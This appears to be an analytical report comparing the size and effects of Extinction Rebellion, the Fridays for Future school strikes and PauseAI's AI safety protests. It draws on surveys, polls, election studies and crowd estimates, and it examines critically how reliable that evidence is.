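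At the start of 2023 Extinction Rebellion published a statement called "We Quit", in which it put attendance ahead of arrest and said it would stop disrupting the public but continue to disrupt the government. By then Just Stop Oil, a newer group, had taken over much of the disruption that made the news. That April, 53 months after the declaration, Extinction Rebellion held a lawful gathering in London called "The Big One". Saunders and Hayes (2024), in *Untangling the differential drivers of protest participation*, compare the people who came with those who had joined the 2019 actions, because the same organisation had staged both protests with different tactics and at different stages of its life. A lawful gathering produces few arrests, so arrests cannot show whether the movement was larger or smaller in 2023 than in 2019.

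### What arrests measured

Arrests were part of the strategy from the beginning. Roger Hallam, one of the founders, explained in February 2019 that if enough people blocked a city, the authorities would have to either let the protest continue or arrest thousands of people and overwhelm the police and the courts. An internal planning document from September 2019 described forcing "a political solution" in this way.

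Arrests also made a convenient measure of commitment. Police record them, so organisers can't exaggerate them as easily as crowd sizes. Protesters who are arrested may face a night in a cell, a day in court, a fine, and trouble with the background checks required for work with children or in social care.

Arrests are still a poor guide to the size of the movement. If the organisers' "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 people, the police arrested no more than about 5 percent of those who took part in April. Saunders and colleagues met many people at the protests who had come only to demonstrate and listen to speeches. The police also decide whom to arrest and when, so a rise in arrests can come from a change in policing. Repeat arrests accounted for 72 of the April total, which barely affects it but would matter more for a smaller group with a few very determined activists.

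Arrests also give a skewed picture of who the activists were, because some people could risk arrest more easily than others. Saunders and colleagues collected details of 213 of the people charged after April, about 23 percent of the total. People aged 65 and over made up 15 percent of those charged but only 9 percent of those interviewed in the streets. One reason may be that retired people have no employer to worry about. A woman born in 1942 told the court that she belonged to the generation "whose complacency has led to this emergency". Women made up 47 percent of those charged but nearly 65 percent of the people surveyed at the April protest.

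Arrest may also have become less daunting over time. The courts mostly gave light penalties, and Saunders and colleagues think the large number of arrests may have made a hearing before magistrates seem fairly routine. If so, an arrest in October 2019 showed somewhat less commitment than one in November 2018. However, many defendants wept in court as they explained what they had done, so the hearings were clearly not routine for them.

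### Who took part

Hallam wanted to recruit people who had never joined an environmental campaign, including people on the right. To test whether he had succeeded, Saunders and colleagues surveyed the London protests of April and October 2019. They approached every fifth demonstrator, interviewed 303 people face to face and handed out leaflets with a link to a longer online questionnaire, which 232 completed.

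About 10 percent of the respondents had never been on a demonstration, compared with 5 percent at two conventional climate marches in London in 2009 and 2010. Half had been on five or fewer, compared with about a third of the earlier marchers. This is surprising, because one might expect a protest designed to get people arrested to attract experienced protesters. In court, the researchers heard 94 defendants plead guilty, and only two had previous convictions for protest.

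Only 212 people answered the question about past protests, and about 22 of them were complete novices. The response rate to the leaflets was 16 percent in April and 13 percent in October, and people under 25 were much less likely to fill in the questionnaire. Since younger protesters had less experience, the true share of newcomers was probably higher than in the survey. The researchers did not survey anyone under 18, and in April they worked only on the opening Monday, when many people with ordinary jobs would have been at work.

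In other ways the protesters were typical of British environmentalists. Around 86 percent had a degree or were studying for one, about twice the national rate, and nearly two-thirds called themselves middle class. The police recorded 90 percent of those arrested in April as white. More than three-quarters of those charged lived in the south of England, and a third came from the West Country, around towns such as Stroud and Totnes. About 1 percent of those surveyed had voted Conservative in 2017.

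Extinction Rebellion therefore found new protesters among people who, according to Saunders and colleagues, were already convinced of the cause and frustrated that neither party politics nor recycling was working. In *The 'new' climate politics of Extinction Rebellion?*, de Moor, Doherty and Hayes (2018) had warned in the group's first month that it would have to confront the political as well as the moral side of climate change. The group described itself as "beyond politics", but its supporters were mostly on the green left.

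During 2019, protesters came to rely less on social media and more on fellow members for information about the protests. In April, social media was the most common way of hearing about the protest, and 32 percent called it their most important source of information. By October that share had fallen to 20 percent, while the share naming fellow members had risen from 6 to 28 percent. Of the October protesters, 85 percent belonged to a local group, 69 percent had already taken part in Extinction Rebellion actions, and about one in eight had been arrested at a protest before.

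This suggests that the movement had built a loyal core in less than a year, but also that by October it was relying more on people it already had. The share of protesters under 25 fell from 24 to 17 percent, perhaps because university terms had started. Still, roughly three in ten of the October protesters were new to the group's actions, so it was still recruiting.

### What Britons thought

The polling company YouGov regularly asks Britons to choose the three most important issues facing the country. Its figures for the environment, some of which Barasi (2019) compiled for the website Carbon Brief in *Polls reveal surge in concern in UK about climate change*, are among the best evidence that Extinction Rebellion had an effect.

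| Date | Percent naming the environment |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 9 |
| Just before the April 2019 occupation | 17 |
| 29 to 30 April 2019 | 24 |
| Early June 2019 | 27 |
| Early in the pandemic, 2020 | Low 20s |
| August 2021 | 37 |
| November 2021, during the COP26 climate summit | 40 |

The jump of 7 points in about two weeks was unusual. Barasi studied public reactions to UN conferences, climate reports, protests and extreme weather between 2006 and 2014 and found only one rise as fast, after the floods of early 2014. The number of people worried about the environment then halved within two weeks once the weather improved. In 2019, by contrast, the share kept rising slowly until the pandemic. Gethin and Pons found that the effects of American protests on salience usually disappeared after three or four months.

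But the environment had already gained 8 points between late 2017 and April 2019, a period mostly before Extinction Rebellion existed. In a government survey in March 2019, concern about climate change was already the highest since the series began in 2013. Some of the later rise also had little to do with the group. The record of 40 percent came during an international summit in Glasgow, long after Extinction Rebellion had stopped growing quickly.

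The larger difficulty is that Extinction Rebellion blocked central London, the BBC showed a David Attenborough documentary on climate change, and Greta Thunberg visited the city in the same ten days of April 2019. All three received heavy news coverage. Kenward and Brick think the occupation was mainly responsible for the jump, since the jump coincided with it and not with one of the big school strikes. But the documentary and the visit happened at the same time as the occupation, so this argument doesn't rule them out. The UN climate panel's October 2018 report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming came too early to explain a sudden jump in April, but it probably contributed to the gradual rise beforehand.

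Polls also cannot separate the effects of these events by asking people what influenced them, because the events were connected. Thunberg had spoken at the declaration in October, and news reports on one event often mentioned the others. In July 2019, 85 percent of Britons told Ipsos MORI that they were concerned about climate change, the highest level the firm had recorded. According to Global Citizen, the firm's pollster credited Extinction Rebellion, the school strikes and local councils' declarations of a climate emergency together.

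The public liked the cause much better than the protests. In a Sky Data poll taken during the April occupation, 60 percent approved of the target of net zero by 2025. In October, YouGov (2019) asked 1,611 adults about protesters' plans to "shut down London" by disrupting roads and public transport. The plans were supported by 37 percent and opposed by 53 percent. A week into the protests, 36 percent of a YouGov sample of 3,482 were supportive and 54 percent were opposed. In both polls, a third were strongly opposed. The questions were about disruptive tactics, so some opponents may have liked the group more than its roadblocks.

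People were also more willing to support the target than to accept what it would involve. In another Sky Data poll, only 28 percent said they would significantly reduce their driving, and the same share said they would significantly reduce their flying. Support for the nuclear freeze had similarly depended on whether pollsters mentioned its possible drawbacks.

Disapproval was strongest after activists climbed onto the roof of an underground train at Canning Town in the morning rush hour and commuters dragged them off. In a YouGov poll of 2,607 adults that day, 63 percent said their sympathies lay with the commuters and 13 percent with the protesters. Even among people aged 18 to 24, only 23 percent sided with the protesters.

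In the Telegram vote, 73 percent of Extinction Rebellion supporters opposed any action on the underground, according to Left Foot Forward's *Extinction Rebellion supporters voted overwhelmingly against tube shutdown going ahead* (2019). So did a gathering of about 1,500 protesters in Trafalgar Square. A small team was able to go ahead anyway because the group gave its members a lot of freedom to act without approval. The same freedom had helped people set up hundreds of local groups.

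### Testing the effect of April 2019

Kenward and Brick tried to measure how the April occupation affected opinion. Their panel, described earlier, answered questions in three waves: 11 to 16 April, 18 to 28 April (during the protest), and 18 May to 6 June. Because the first wave accidentally overlapped with two days of the protest, they removed 30 people who answered on those days and had already heard of Extinction Rebellion.

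The clearest change was in the share of people in Britain who had heard of Extinction Rebellion, which rose from 9 percent before the protest to 48 percent during it and 50 percent afterwards. The group had held its first public action about seven months earlier. By comparison, 43 percent of Americans had never heard of the freeze campaign when it was almost two years old.

Changes in opinion were much smaller. The opinion figures below are in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. A change of 0.2 is usually called small.

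| Opinion | Change in average, before to after | Change in spread, before to after |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental concern | 0.16 (significant) | 0.08 |
| Dissatisfaction with government action | 0.01 | –0.05 |
| Support for disruptive protest | 0.15 | 0.36 (significant) |
| Intention to take part in activism | –0.05 | 0.18 (significant) |
| Support for a citizens' assembly | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Only concern about the environment rose by an amount unlikely to be due to chance. The second column shows that opinions about protest became more divided, as some people grew keener on disruption and activism and others less keen, but concern about the environment did not. Kenward and Brick found no sign that disruptive protest turned opponents of the group against the cause.

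The increase in concern is less secure than it looks. The researchers compared averages for five opinions over three intervals, which makes 15 tests. The two significant results each had a probability of 1 percent or slightly more of arising by chance, and a strict correction for 15 tests would require about 0.3 percent. They had registered their predictions beforehand, which makes a lucky result less likely, but they had predicted that all five opinions would change. They did not register their analysis of how far opinions spread out, and they call it exploratory.

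The sample also shrank by 35 percent between the first wave and the second. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers prevents dropouts from creating a false change, but the people who left may have reacted differently from those who stayed. Some questions referred to "environmental campaigners" before the protest and "Extinction Rebellion" in the later waves, and people could feel differently about the two.

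The closest thing to a control group was the 223 people who still had not heard of Extinction Rebellion by the second wave. Their support for disruption didn't change, while support rose by 0.20 of a standard deviation among the 250 people who had learned of Extinction Rebellion since the first wave. This suggests that learning about the protest made people more favourable to it, though people who were already sympathetic may also have paid more attention to the news. Concern, the only measure whose average rose, showed no such difference, so its rise cannot be traced to knowledge of the protest.

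The media experiment avoids that problem because it randomly assigned what each participant saw. The activist's video raised support for disruption by about 0.6 of a standard deviation but people's intentions to take part by only about 0.1. It also made viewers somewhat more dissatisfied with the government's record, which neither the BBC report nor the *Daily Mail* article did. Kenward and Brick conclude that protesters can win passive support far more easily than recruits, and persuade people best when they reach them directly.

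A separate study, *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?*, used a large household survey to compare people questioned before and after the April protest. Those questioned afterwards were less likely to oppose green behaviour and policies, but also less willing to pay extra for environmentally friendly goods. Views of how serious or close the environmental crisis was had not changed. Both studies find that the protest didn't alienate people from the cause, but only one finds a small rise in concern.

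### What happened in Parliament

Admirers of Extinction Rebellion often credit it with changing the law. *Grassroots Campaigns Can Influence Climate Policy* (Burgess, 2021) presents the group's 2019 protests as a success of this kind. Three decisions support the claim to different degrees.

On 1 May 2019, less than a week after the occupation ended, the House of Commons approved a motion from the opposition Labour Party declaring a climate emergency. Of the three decisions, this is the easiest to link to Extinction Rebellion, because the group had demanded such a declaration and had just spent ten days blocking central London, including Parliament Square. But Thunberg had also been in Westminster in April, and local councils had been declaring emergencies of their own. The motion did not bind the government to do anything, so it was also an easy way for MPs to respond to all of them.

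In June 2019 Parliament legally required Britain to reach net zero emissions by 2050, 25 years later than Extinction Rebellion had demanded. The group can't have started the process that led to the law. Ministers had asked their official climate advisers to consider a tougher target in mid-October 2018, a week after the UN panel's report and two weeks before the group's declaration in Parliament Square. The advisers recommended 2050 in early May 2019. The change in public mood may have helped the law through Parliament with little resistance.

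The third decision was to hold a national citizens' assembly on climate change, which several House of Commons committees convened in 2020. Extinction Rebellion probably had some influence on this decision, since an assembly was its most distinctive demand. That influence is unlikely to have come through public opinion, because support for an assembly had not risen significantly in the Kenward and Brick panel. Politicians may have been responding directly to the protesters. The assembly considered how to reach the 2050 target, not Extinction Rebellion's 2025 target, and it could only advise, whereas the group wanted the public's decisions to guide the government.

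The new target did not lead quickly to the policies needed to meet it. Kenward and Brick point out that in 2022 the government's own advisers still reported "major failures in delivery" and considered its plans inadequate to meet its targets.

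## Fridays for Future, 2018 to 2020

Fridays for Future asked less of its supporters than Extinction Rebellion did, since pupils had only to miss a few lessons rather than risk arrest. It began on 20 August 2018, when Greta Thunberg sat alone outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. She came back every school day for three weeks and posted about it on Instagram and Twitter, according to the University of Tartu's *Who follows in the steps of Greta Thunberg*. The protest then became a weekly strike on Fridays, and one of its Twitter hashtags, #FridaysForFuture, gave the movement its name.

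### From one striker to several million

The strikes grew slowly at first, spreading to a neighbouring municipality and then to Gothenburg, Malmö, Umeå and Örebro. On 2 November 2018, two and a half months after Thunberg began, people joined the strikes in 19 places across Sweden and in other countries. *Protest for a future* (Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues, 2019) describes the Swedish numbers in this early phase as "not very large". Up to March 2019, the Friday gatherings in Stockholm never drew more than a couple of hundred people.

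The strikes spread to Germany in late 2018. By the end of January 2019, five months after the movement began, about 50,000 people had taken part there in around 50 places, according to *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024), a study of the strikes' effects in Germany.

The first global strike took place on 15 March 2019, just under seven months after the movement began. The University of Tartu puts the turnout at more than one million people at 2,200 events in 125 countries, while Wahlström and colleagues put it at more than 1.6 million. Organisers probably supplied much of the data. The Swedish figure of about 25,000 people at 161 events, for example, comes from the movement's own website. Germany accounted for about 300,000 people, between a fifth and a third of the world total, depending on which estimate is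 right.

The second global strike took place on 24 May, two days before Germany voted in the European Parliament election. *Protest for a future II* (De Moor, Uba and colleagues, 2020) gives the strike's date in its history of the campaign but no turnout.

The movement peaked with the third global strike, held from 20 to 27 September 2019, 13 months after the movement began. De Moor and colleagues give a reported total of 7.6 million participants at more than 6,000 events in 185 countries. Thunberg led a march of 250,000 in New York, and some claimed that up to 500,000 marched in Montreal. The total covers a week in which many cities held two or more demonstrations, so anyone who marched twice is counted twice. The number of different people must have been lower, though nobody knows by how much.

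Turnout had therefore grown nearly fivefold in six months, if the 1.6 million figure for March is right. German turnout grew at almost the same rate, to about 1.4 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *"Fridays for Future" strikes have expanded far beyond just students*. That was roughly 1.7 percent of the population. If organisers exaggerated both totals by a similar proportion, the growth rate would still be about right.

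The survey teams working with Wahlström and de Moor made their own estimates for the demonstrations they attended. They covered seven cities on both occasions.

| City | 15 March 2019 | 20 to 27 September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 15,000–25,000 | 100,000–270,000 |
| Brussels | 30,000–35,000 | 15,000 |
| Florence | 10,000–30,000 | 50,000 |
| Malmö | 600–650 | 1,500 |
| Stockholm | 3,000–5,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
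| Vienna | 15,000–25,000 | 30,000 |
| Warsaw | 6,700 | 12,000 |

The seven crowds together grew a little more than threefold, based on the midpoint of each range. Reported worldwide turnout grew more, but the number of events also nearly tripled, so events in new places may account for the difference. The Stockholm crowd grew at least eightfold, while the Brussels crowd halved. The range for Berlin in September is as wide as the gaps between police and organiser estimates at other large marches.

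### The fall in 2020

A fourth global strike took place on 29 November 2019. A few months later the pandemic stopped mass gatherings, and Fabel and colleagues write that the movement in Germany "ground largely to a halt". Global strikes on 24 April and 25 September 2020 still reached the main evening news there. *Protesting for the Future in Pandemic Contexts* describes the pandemic as abruptly interrupting a cycle of protest that had brought out millions.

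The pandemic may not fully explain the fall in turnout. Hohmann writes in *The German Environmental Movement in Transition* that public interest in the climate began to fade shortly after the September strike. But restrictions began only about six months after turnout peaked, so there was little time to see whether it would have fallen without them.

By the time restrictions eased, other groups had taken over the headlines. In *Seeking attention, provoking reactance* (2024), Bitschnau argues that Fridays for Future had lost political prominence and been replaced by groups more interested in civil disobedience than in mass rallies. From 2022 the German media concentrated on Last Generation, whose members blocked roads and airports. In Streyczek's *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (2025), the median Last Generation protest in 2022 and 2023 had ten participants, among protests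 with recorded attendance. A group that small could make national news by stopping traffic, but not by holding a school strike.

Fridays for Future continued on a smaller scale. It planned strikes in more than 100 cities ahead of a later German election, according to the Green European Journal. That is twice as many places as in January 2019, but the number of planned strikes does not show how many people came. German activists told the journal that bringing thousands into the streets might no longer be enough.

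### How it spread without members

People could take part in Fridays for Future without joining it. Thunberg's protest was easy to copy, because a pupil needed only a placard and a public building to stand outside on a Friday. Because the strikes were weekly, anyone who missed one could go to the next, and each town had a small regular gathering that could host a much larger protest.

One of the main organisers of the Stockholm protest on 15 March had hoped for more than 1,000 people and expected fewer, but between 3,000 and 5,000 came, in cold rain. She had planned only a rally beside the parliament. In the days before, some school classes announced that they would walk there together from a nearby square. More and more people joined them, so the event began with a march. In Malmö the organisers expected about 200 people and got at least 600.

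The weekly strikes were much smaller than the global ones, and some accounts confuse the two. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) refers to more than a million students in weekly protests, a figure that fits only the global strike days.

The best evidence on how people came to take part comes from the two surveys of demonstrators. In each city, researchers called pointers counted rows of marchers and chose whom to approach, because interviewers tend to pick friendly-looking people when they choose for themselves. The interviewers handed out leaflets with a link to an online questionnaire. In March, 1,905 people in 13 cities in nine European countries completed it, and in September 3,154 people did in 19 cities in 16 countries, including the United States, Mexico and Australia.

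Response rates among people who took a leaflet ranged from 12 to 30 percent in March and from 8 to 34 percent in September. The researchers also left out most of the youngest strikers, those under 14 in March and under 15 in most countries in September. In Stockholm in March, 76 percent of the people who gave only a short street interview were under 20, compared with 54 percent of those who completed the questionnaire. The surveys therefore probably make the crowds look older than they were.

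Schools provided ready-made networks for recruiting protesters. In March, 33 percent of the school students surveyed said someone had personally asked them to come. Of those asked, 71 percent were invited by friends, about half by schoolmates, 17 percent by teachers and 15 percent by parents. Fewer than 3 percent of school students came alone, compared with around 20 percent of adults.

Some 72 percent of the school students surveyed had asked someone else to come, and about two-thirds of the people of all ages who did so had not been invited themselves. So recruitment seems to have started in many places at once rather than spreading from a few organisers. De Moor and colleagues caution that a survey of people who turned up will overstate how many people invite others, because those who do are likely to go themselves.

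News of the strikes spread through social media between places whose residents did not know each other. The share of demonstrators who named social media as their most important source of information rose from 33 percent in March 2019 to 41 percent in September. During the same year, Extinction Rebellion's protesters came to rely less on social media and more on fellow members.

Böken (2023), in *Global Networks, Local Protests*, measured how strikes spread through social media connections between places in Europe. Connected places might strike at similar rates because they resemble each other, so he used the weather, which affects whether a strike goes ahead but is unrelated to local politics. An increase of one standard deviation in a place's exposure to strikes elsewhere doubled the chance of a strike there the following week. On average, a week of protests set off protests in 0.28 other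 places. If each of those set off 0.28 more, the chain would add about 0.4 of a protest in total before dying out. Online copying can therefore explain part of the spread, but the movement also needed Thunberg's fame, the news coverage and the shared dates of the global strikes.

Taking part was easy, which brought in beginners. For 38 percent of the school students surveyed in March, it was their first demonstration, ranging from 23 percent in Brussels to 51 percent in Bremen. The average at earlier demonstrations of other kinds was 10 percent. Part of the gap is due to age, since a 15-year-old has had few chances to protest. But only about 10 percent of the school students belonged to or gave money to an environmental organisation, compared with 35 percent of the adults. The nuclear freeze campaign had drawn its first supporters from churches and peace groups, while Fridays for Future reached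 people who belonged to no such group.

In March, 45 percent of school students said that Thunberg had affected their decision to join. The figure was higher in Malmö and Stockholm and lower in Brussels, where a separate movement, Youth for Climate, had its own well-known leaders. By September her influence had weakened, according to de Moor and colleagues.

By the September peak, the crowd had also become older, as parents, teachers and other adults joined the pupils. Organisers in many places had asked adults to join the September strike. Between March and September, the share of demonstrators aged 14 to 19 fell from 45 to 31 percent, and the median age rose from 21 to 28. If these shares were typical worldwide, the number of teenagers roughly tripled, while the number of other people grew about sixfold. University-educated families were over-represented throughout. In March, 71 percent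 of the school students had at least one parent with a degree.

### What the strikes did to German votes and opinion

Germany offers the best evidence of the movement's effects, because it had large strikes in most counties and several elections soon afterwards. Three studies examine these effects in different ways.

Fabel and colleagues asked whether more adults voted for the Green party where more local young people went on strike. No record existed of how many strikers came from each county, so they used local authorities, social media and the movement's website to collect the dates and places of 3,906 climate protests held in 2019. They also bought data on journeys within and between counties, derived from mobile phone locations.

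For every pair of counties, the researchers worked out the usual number of journeys on days without a strike and adjusted it for the date. They treated journeys above this number to a county with a strike as trips to the strike. Suppose 10,000 journeys a day are normally made from one county to a nearby city, and 10,900 are made on a strike day. If a general rise in travel that day accounts for 100 of the extra journeys, the method attributes the other 800 to the strike. Its estimates matched the attendance figures that some authorities had kept, and the same method correctly predicted how many football fans travelled to away matches.

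The researchers then compared each county's Green vote with its vote in the previous election of the same kind, for European, federal and state elections. This gave 960 observations. Counties with strike participation one standard deviation higher had a Green gain about 0.76 percentage points larger, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.99. The average gain was 5.9 points, and the Greens' average share in the previous elections was 15.4 percent. The difference therefore amounts to about 5 percent of the earlier Green vote. (The paper itself gives 0.5 percent, which appears to be a slip.)

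The difference was about the same in the 2019 elections as in those held after the pandemic began, so it lasted at least two years.

The main threat to this result is that some counties may have been becoming more concerned about the environment anyway, which would produce both more strikers and more Green voters. Fabel and colleagues looked at earlier elections and found no sign that counties with many strikers had already been moving towards the Greens, even after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 made the environment a prominent issue.

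They also used the rain on 15 March 2019 to test the result. Unusually heavy rain kept some pupils at home for reasons unrelated to local politics, so counties that had it should have seen smaller strikes and, if strikes win votes, smaller Green gains. This method gave an effect of 0.43 points, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.85, which barely excludes zero. The standard version of the calculation gave a much larger estimate that was not statistically significant, and the direct link between rain and the Green vote was not significant at the 5 percent level either. The rain test therefore gives weak support to the main result. The researchers also had no data on the strength of local Green party branches, which may have both helped organise strikes and won votes.

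Their evidence on how the strikes worked is more persuasive. In a daily opinion poll with 76,563 respondents, people with children at home became more likely to say they would switch to the Greens as local strike participation rose, while people without children did not. The effect appeared only among respondents aged 31 to 55, who are the most likely to have children at school. A general shift in local opinion would have affected people without children too, so pupils seem to have persuaded their parents.

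Even if the whole effect is real, it is modest compared with the Greens' overall rise. A one-standard-deviation increase in strike participation is associated with about an eighth of the party's average gain, though comparing counties misses any votes the Greens gained everywhere from national news coverage.

António Valentim, a political scientist, studied whether it matters how often people see a protest near their home. He collected data on German strikes and compared changes in the Green vote between places that had strikes and places that did not. *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, ICS-Ulisboa's announcement of a seminar he gave on the research in Lisbon, reports a rise in the Green vote that grew with repeated exposure. An earlier summary, *Environmental protests and political behaviour*, cites panel surveys and online petition signatures as further support for the argument.

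Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review* (2026) reports that places with strikes between 2018 and 2021 had a Green vote 2.16 percent higher in the 2021 federal election, and that each additional strike added about 0.5 percent. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in such findings. It is unclear whether the figures are percentages or percentage points. On a vote share of 15 percent, a 2.16 percent increase would be only about a third of a percentage point.

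Valentim's design does not show how long the effect of one strike lasts. The election took place two years after the movement's peak, but he counted strikes up to 2021, and some may have happened shortly before the vote. The main threat to his estimate is that strikes recur where committed activists organise them, such as in university towns, and those places may have been moving towards the Greens faster than others. Comparing changes removes fixed differences between places but not differences in their trends. He may also have had few places without strikes to compare with, since Fabel and colleagues found at least one strike in 93 percent of German counties in 2019 alone.

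Brehm and Gruhl found that concern rose by an average of 1.2 points in the two weeks after a protest, counting both school strikes and acts of civil disobedience. The rise was 0.98 points after the global school strikes and 1.62 points after acts of civil disobedience. The school strike result is only narrowly statistically significant, and the two estimates are too uncertain to show that either kind of protest raises concern more.

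The increase in concern came from people who had not been concerned at all before, and there was no clear sign that people who were already concerned became more so. For every ten points by which concern was higher before a protest, the increase afterwards was about 1.4 points smaller. In 2015, 81 percent of Germans were already concerned, so protests had limited room to change minds. Concern was still measurably higher 29 to 42 days after a protest. Beyond six weeks only 481 interviews remained, too few to show whether the effect had ended.

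Brehm and Gruhl included only protests that had appeared in the evening news of Germany's two main public broadcasters. Their estimate therefore applies only to protests that made the national news, and an unreported strike may have changed nothing. The estimate could also be wrong if something else in the news moved opinion at the same time. They adjusted for elections and UN climate conferences, but could not adjust for every such event.

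Streyczek found signs of this problem in German opinion around 29 Last Generation protests in 2022. Concern about the environment rose one or two days before the protests, mostly among people who followed the news daily. He suggests that news events stirred up both the public and the activists. The problem is less serious for the global school strikes, which took place on the same date everywhere. Brehm and Gruhl also got similar results when they left out the last week before each protest.

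Outside Germany, *From Streets to Ballots* (Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha, 2024) found that climate protests increased climate-related internet searches and news coverage in Europe and the United States, and that the school strikes increased Green support in the 2019 European elections. Fabel and colleagues warn that the voting effect may depend on local conditions. German voters could choose an established Green party under proportional representation, which gives smaller parties seats in line with their votes.

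### Whether salience outlasted the strikes

In Germany, the share of voters naming the environment among the most pressing problems rose from around 10 percent to almost 60 percent during 2019, according to Fabel and colleagues. The figures come from the Politbarometer, a survey of about 1,250 voters every two or three weeks. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* notes that the rise appears to coincide with the strikes of March, May and September, though growing concern may also have increased turnout.

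The salience of the environment fell in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic and the economic recovery topped the political agenda. It later rose to a record level in Britain, but there is no sign of a lasting recovery in Germany. Hohmann writes that the climate barely featured in the 2025 federal election campaign, when the Greens lost three percentage points.

Concern about the climate lasted better than the issue's salience. Streyczek reports that 51 percent of respondents to the 2022 wave of the household panel that Brehm and Gruhl used said they were very worried about the climate.

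Support for the protests has declined in Germany. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, reported in Baltic News' *German appetite for climate protests waning*, 57 percent of Germans did not support frequent protests by Fridays for Future, up from 49 percent a year earlier. Almost 70 percent opposed more radical actions such as blockades and hunger strikes, up four points, which was half the increase for Fridays for Future protests.

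## AI safety activism, 2023 to 2026

AI safety activism began in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI and the group held its first protest. Like the first school strike, the protest was tiny. It drew "only a handful of people", according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal that two of the group's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, published in mid-2026.

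PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its public statement originally asked for a "temporary" pause, but PauseAI removed the word in September 2025 because some people took it as a prediction that the pause would be short.

### Protests from May 2023 to November 2026

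The movement spread to new countries before it drew crowds. PauseAI and its allies called protests for 21 October 2023 in seven cities in six countries, from San Francisco to Melbourne, shortly before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. Gordon (2024) reported in TIME, in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, that protests had taken place in thirteen countries by May 2024, when the movement was a year old. These figures do not measure attendance.

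The London protests are the best documented. In a funding appeal written after the march of February 2026, PauseAI UK published a chart of their growth, which a reader disputed in the comments. He put turnout at about 20 in both November 2023 and May 2024, and called the February 2025 figure surprisingly low. The group's director, Joseph Miller, accepted his points as "basically valid". Miller said he had been busy in early 2025 and had put much less work into that protest, and that attendance always depends heavily on how much work goes into organising.

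In June 2025, 25 months after the movement began, PauseAI UK protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI called this the largest AI safety protest ever. More than 100 people had signed up. The reader suggested that about 75 came, although the series later in his comment appears to use 40. Transformer reported "just a few dozen".

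The London march of 28 February 2026 was several times larger. In March, Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at "between a few dozen and a couple hundred people", a wide range from a single journalist.

PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in September 2026. On the weekend of 21 November, PauseAI UK marched through London again, from the BBC's headquarters to the entrance of Downing Street. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, put the turnout at "hundreds" (*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*).

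| Date | Months since May 2023 | Place | Attendance | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 0 | First PauseAI protest | A handful | Organisers |
| 21 October 2023 | 5 | Seven cities, six countries | Unknown | – |
| November 2023 | 6 | Britain | About 20 | Reader of the organisers' chart |
| May 2024 | 12 | Britain | About 20 | Reader of the organisers' chart |
| June 2025 | 25 | London | 40 to 75 | Same reader; a journalist wrote "a few dozen" |
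| 28 February 2026 | 33 | London | 300 at peak, 500 over the day | Organisers and a journalist |
| March 2026 | 34 | San Francisco | A few dozen to 200 | Journalist |
| September 2026 | 40 | Paris, London, Berlin | Unknown | – |
| 21 November 2026 | 42 | London | "Hundreds" | News agency |

The table leaves out a rally in the autumn of 2026 outside the London headquarters of Palantir, a data and defence software company. Formosa Deportiva reports that hundreds attended. Activists for many causes target Palantir, and the protesters' demands are unclear, so the rally may not have been part of the AI safety movement.

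### Whom the London figures include

The published figures for February 2026 are not fully independent. PauseAI's press release, PauseAI UK's appeal and the appeal by da Rui and Fournes all give about 300, but they come from the same federation. Transformer reported an "estimated 300" without identifying who made the estimate.

Miller said PauseAI UK's figures are roughly the most people present at one time. He called the February figure of 300 "highly uncertain" because the crowd was too big to see all at once from any spot on the route. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including the discussion afterwards, so it does not contradict his estimate.

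It is unclear how many of the marchers wanted a pause. Pull the Plug campaigns mainly against present harms from AI, and PauseAI UK wrote that the two groups were there in equal numbers. The reader therefore counted half of the 300 marchers, or 150 people, as supporting a pause. He also noted that 227 people had signed up on PauseAI's event page, and that the crowd seemed to be larger than that only because Pull the Plug had its own sign-up page. Miller replied that 150 was a little low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people came for both causes.

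This affects the comparison with November, when PauseAI UK organised the protest, because the relevant figure for February may then be between 150 and 300. Anadolu and Yeni Şafak both reported "hundreds" in November, but Yeni Şafak took its interviews from Anadolu, so the two reports probably rest on a single observation. "Hundreds" could mean 200 people or 900. If 200 came, the November crowd was smaller than the whole February crowd, though PauseAI's own following had probably grown a little.

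Pull the Plug called a separate march for 5 December, also starting at the BBC. On its page *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group objects to misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage from data centres. People who sign up can choose a "bloc", such as climate, trade union or student. Two marches two weeks apart may draw more people in total than one joint march, but neither crowd would be directly comparable with February's.

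### The claim that protests double every seven months

PauseAI UK wrote that attendance at its protests had doubled "approximately every 7 months". This is consistent with the rise in attendance from 20 in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026. That fifteenfold increase amounts to 3.9 doublings in 27 months, or one every seven months, rounded up slightly.

Other reasonable choices give very different answers. If only 150 people in February counted as PauseAI's, the doubling time over the same period is more than nine months. If the series starts in June 2025 with 75 people and ends with 300, it is four months. Attendance did not grow between November 2023 and May 2024. There were so few events, each dependent on how hard a small team worked, that two flat years followed by a jump fit the data at least as well as steady exponential growth. Miller said he had not meant people to take the specific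 figure of seven months seriously, only that the protests were growing and the growth was speeding up.

If the trend had continued from a crowd of 300 in February, about 700 people would have marched in November. The word "hundreds" could describe either that number or a crowd no larger than February's.

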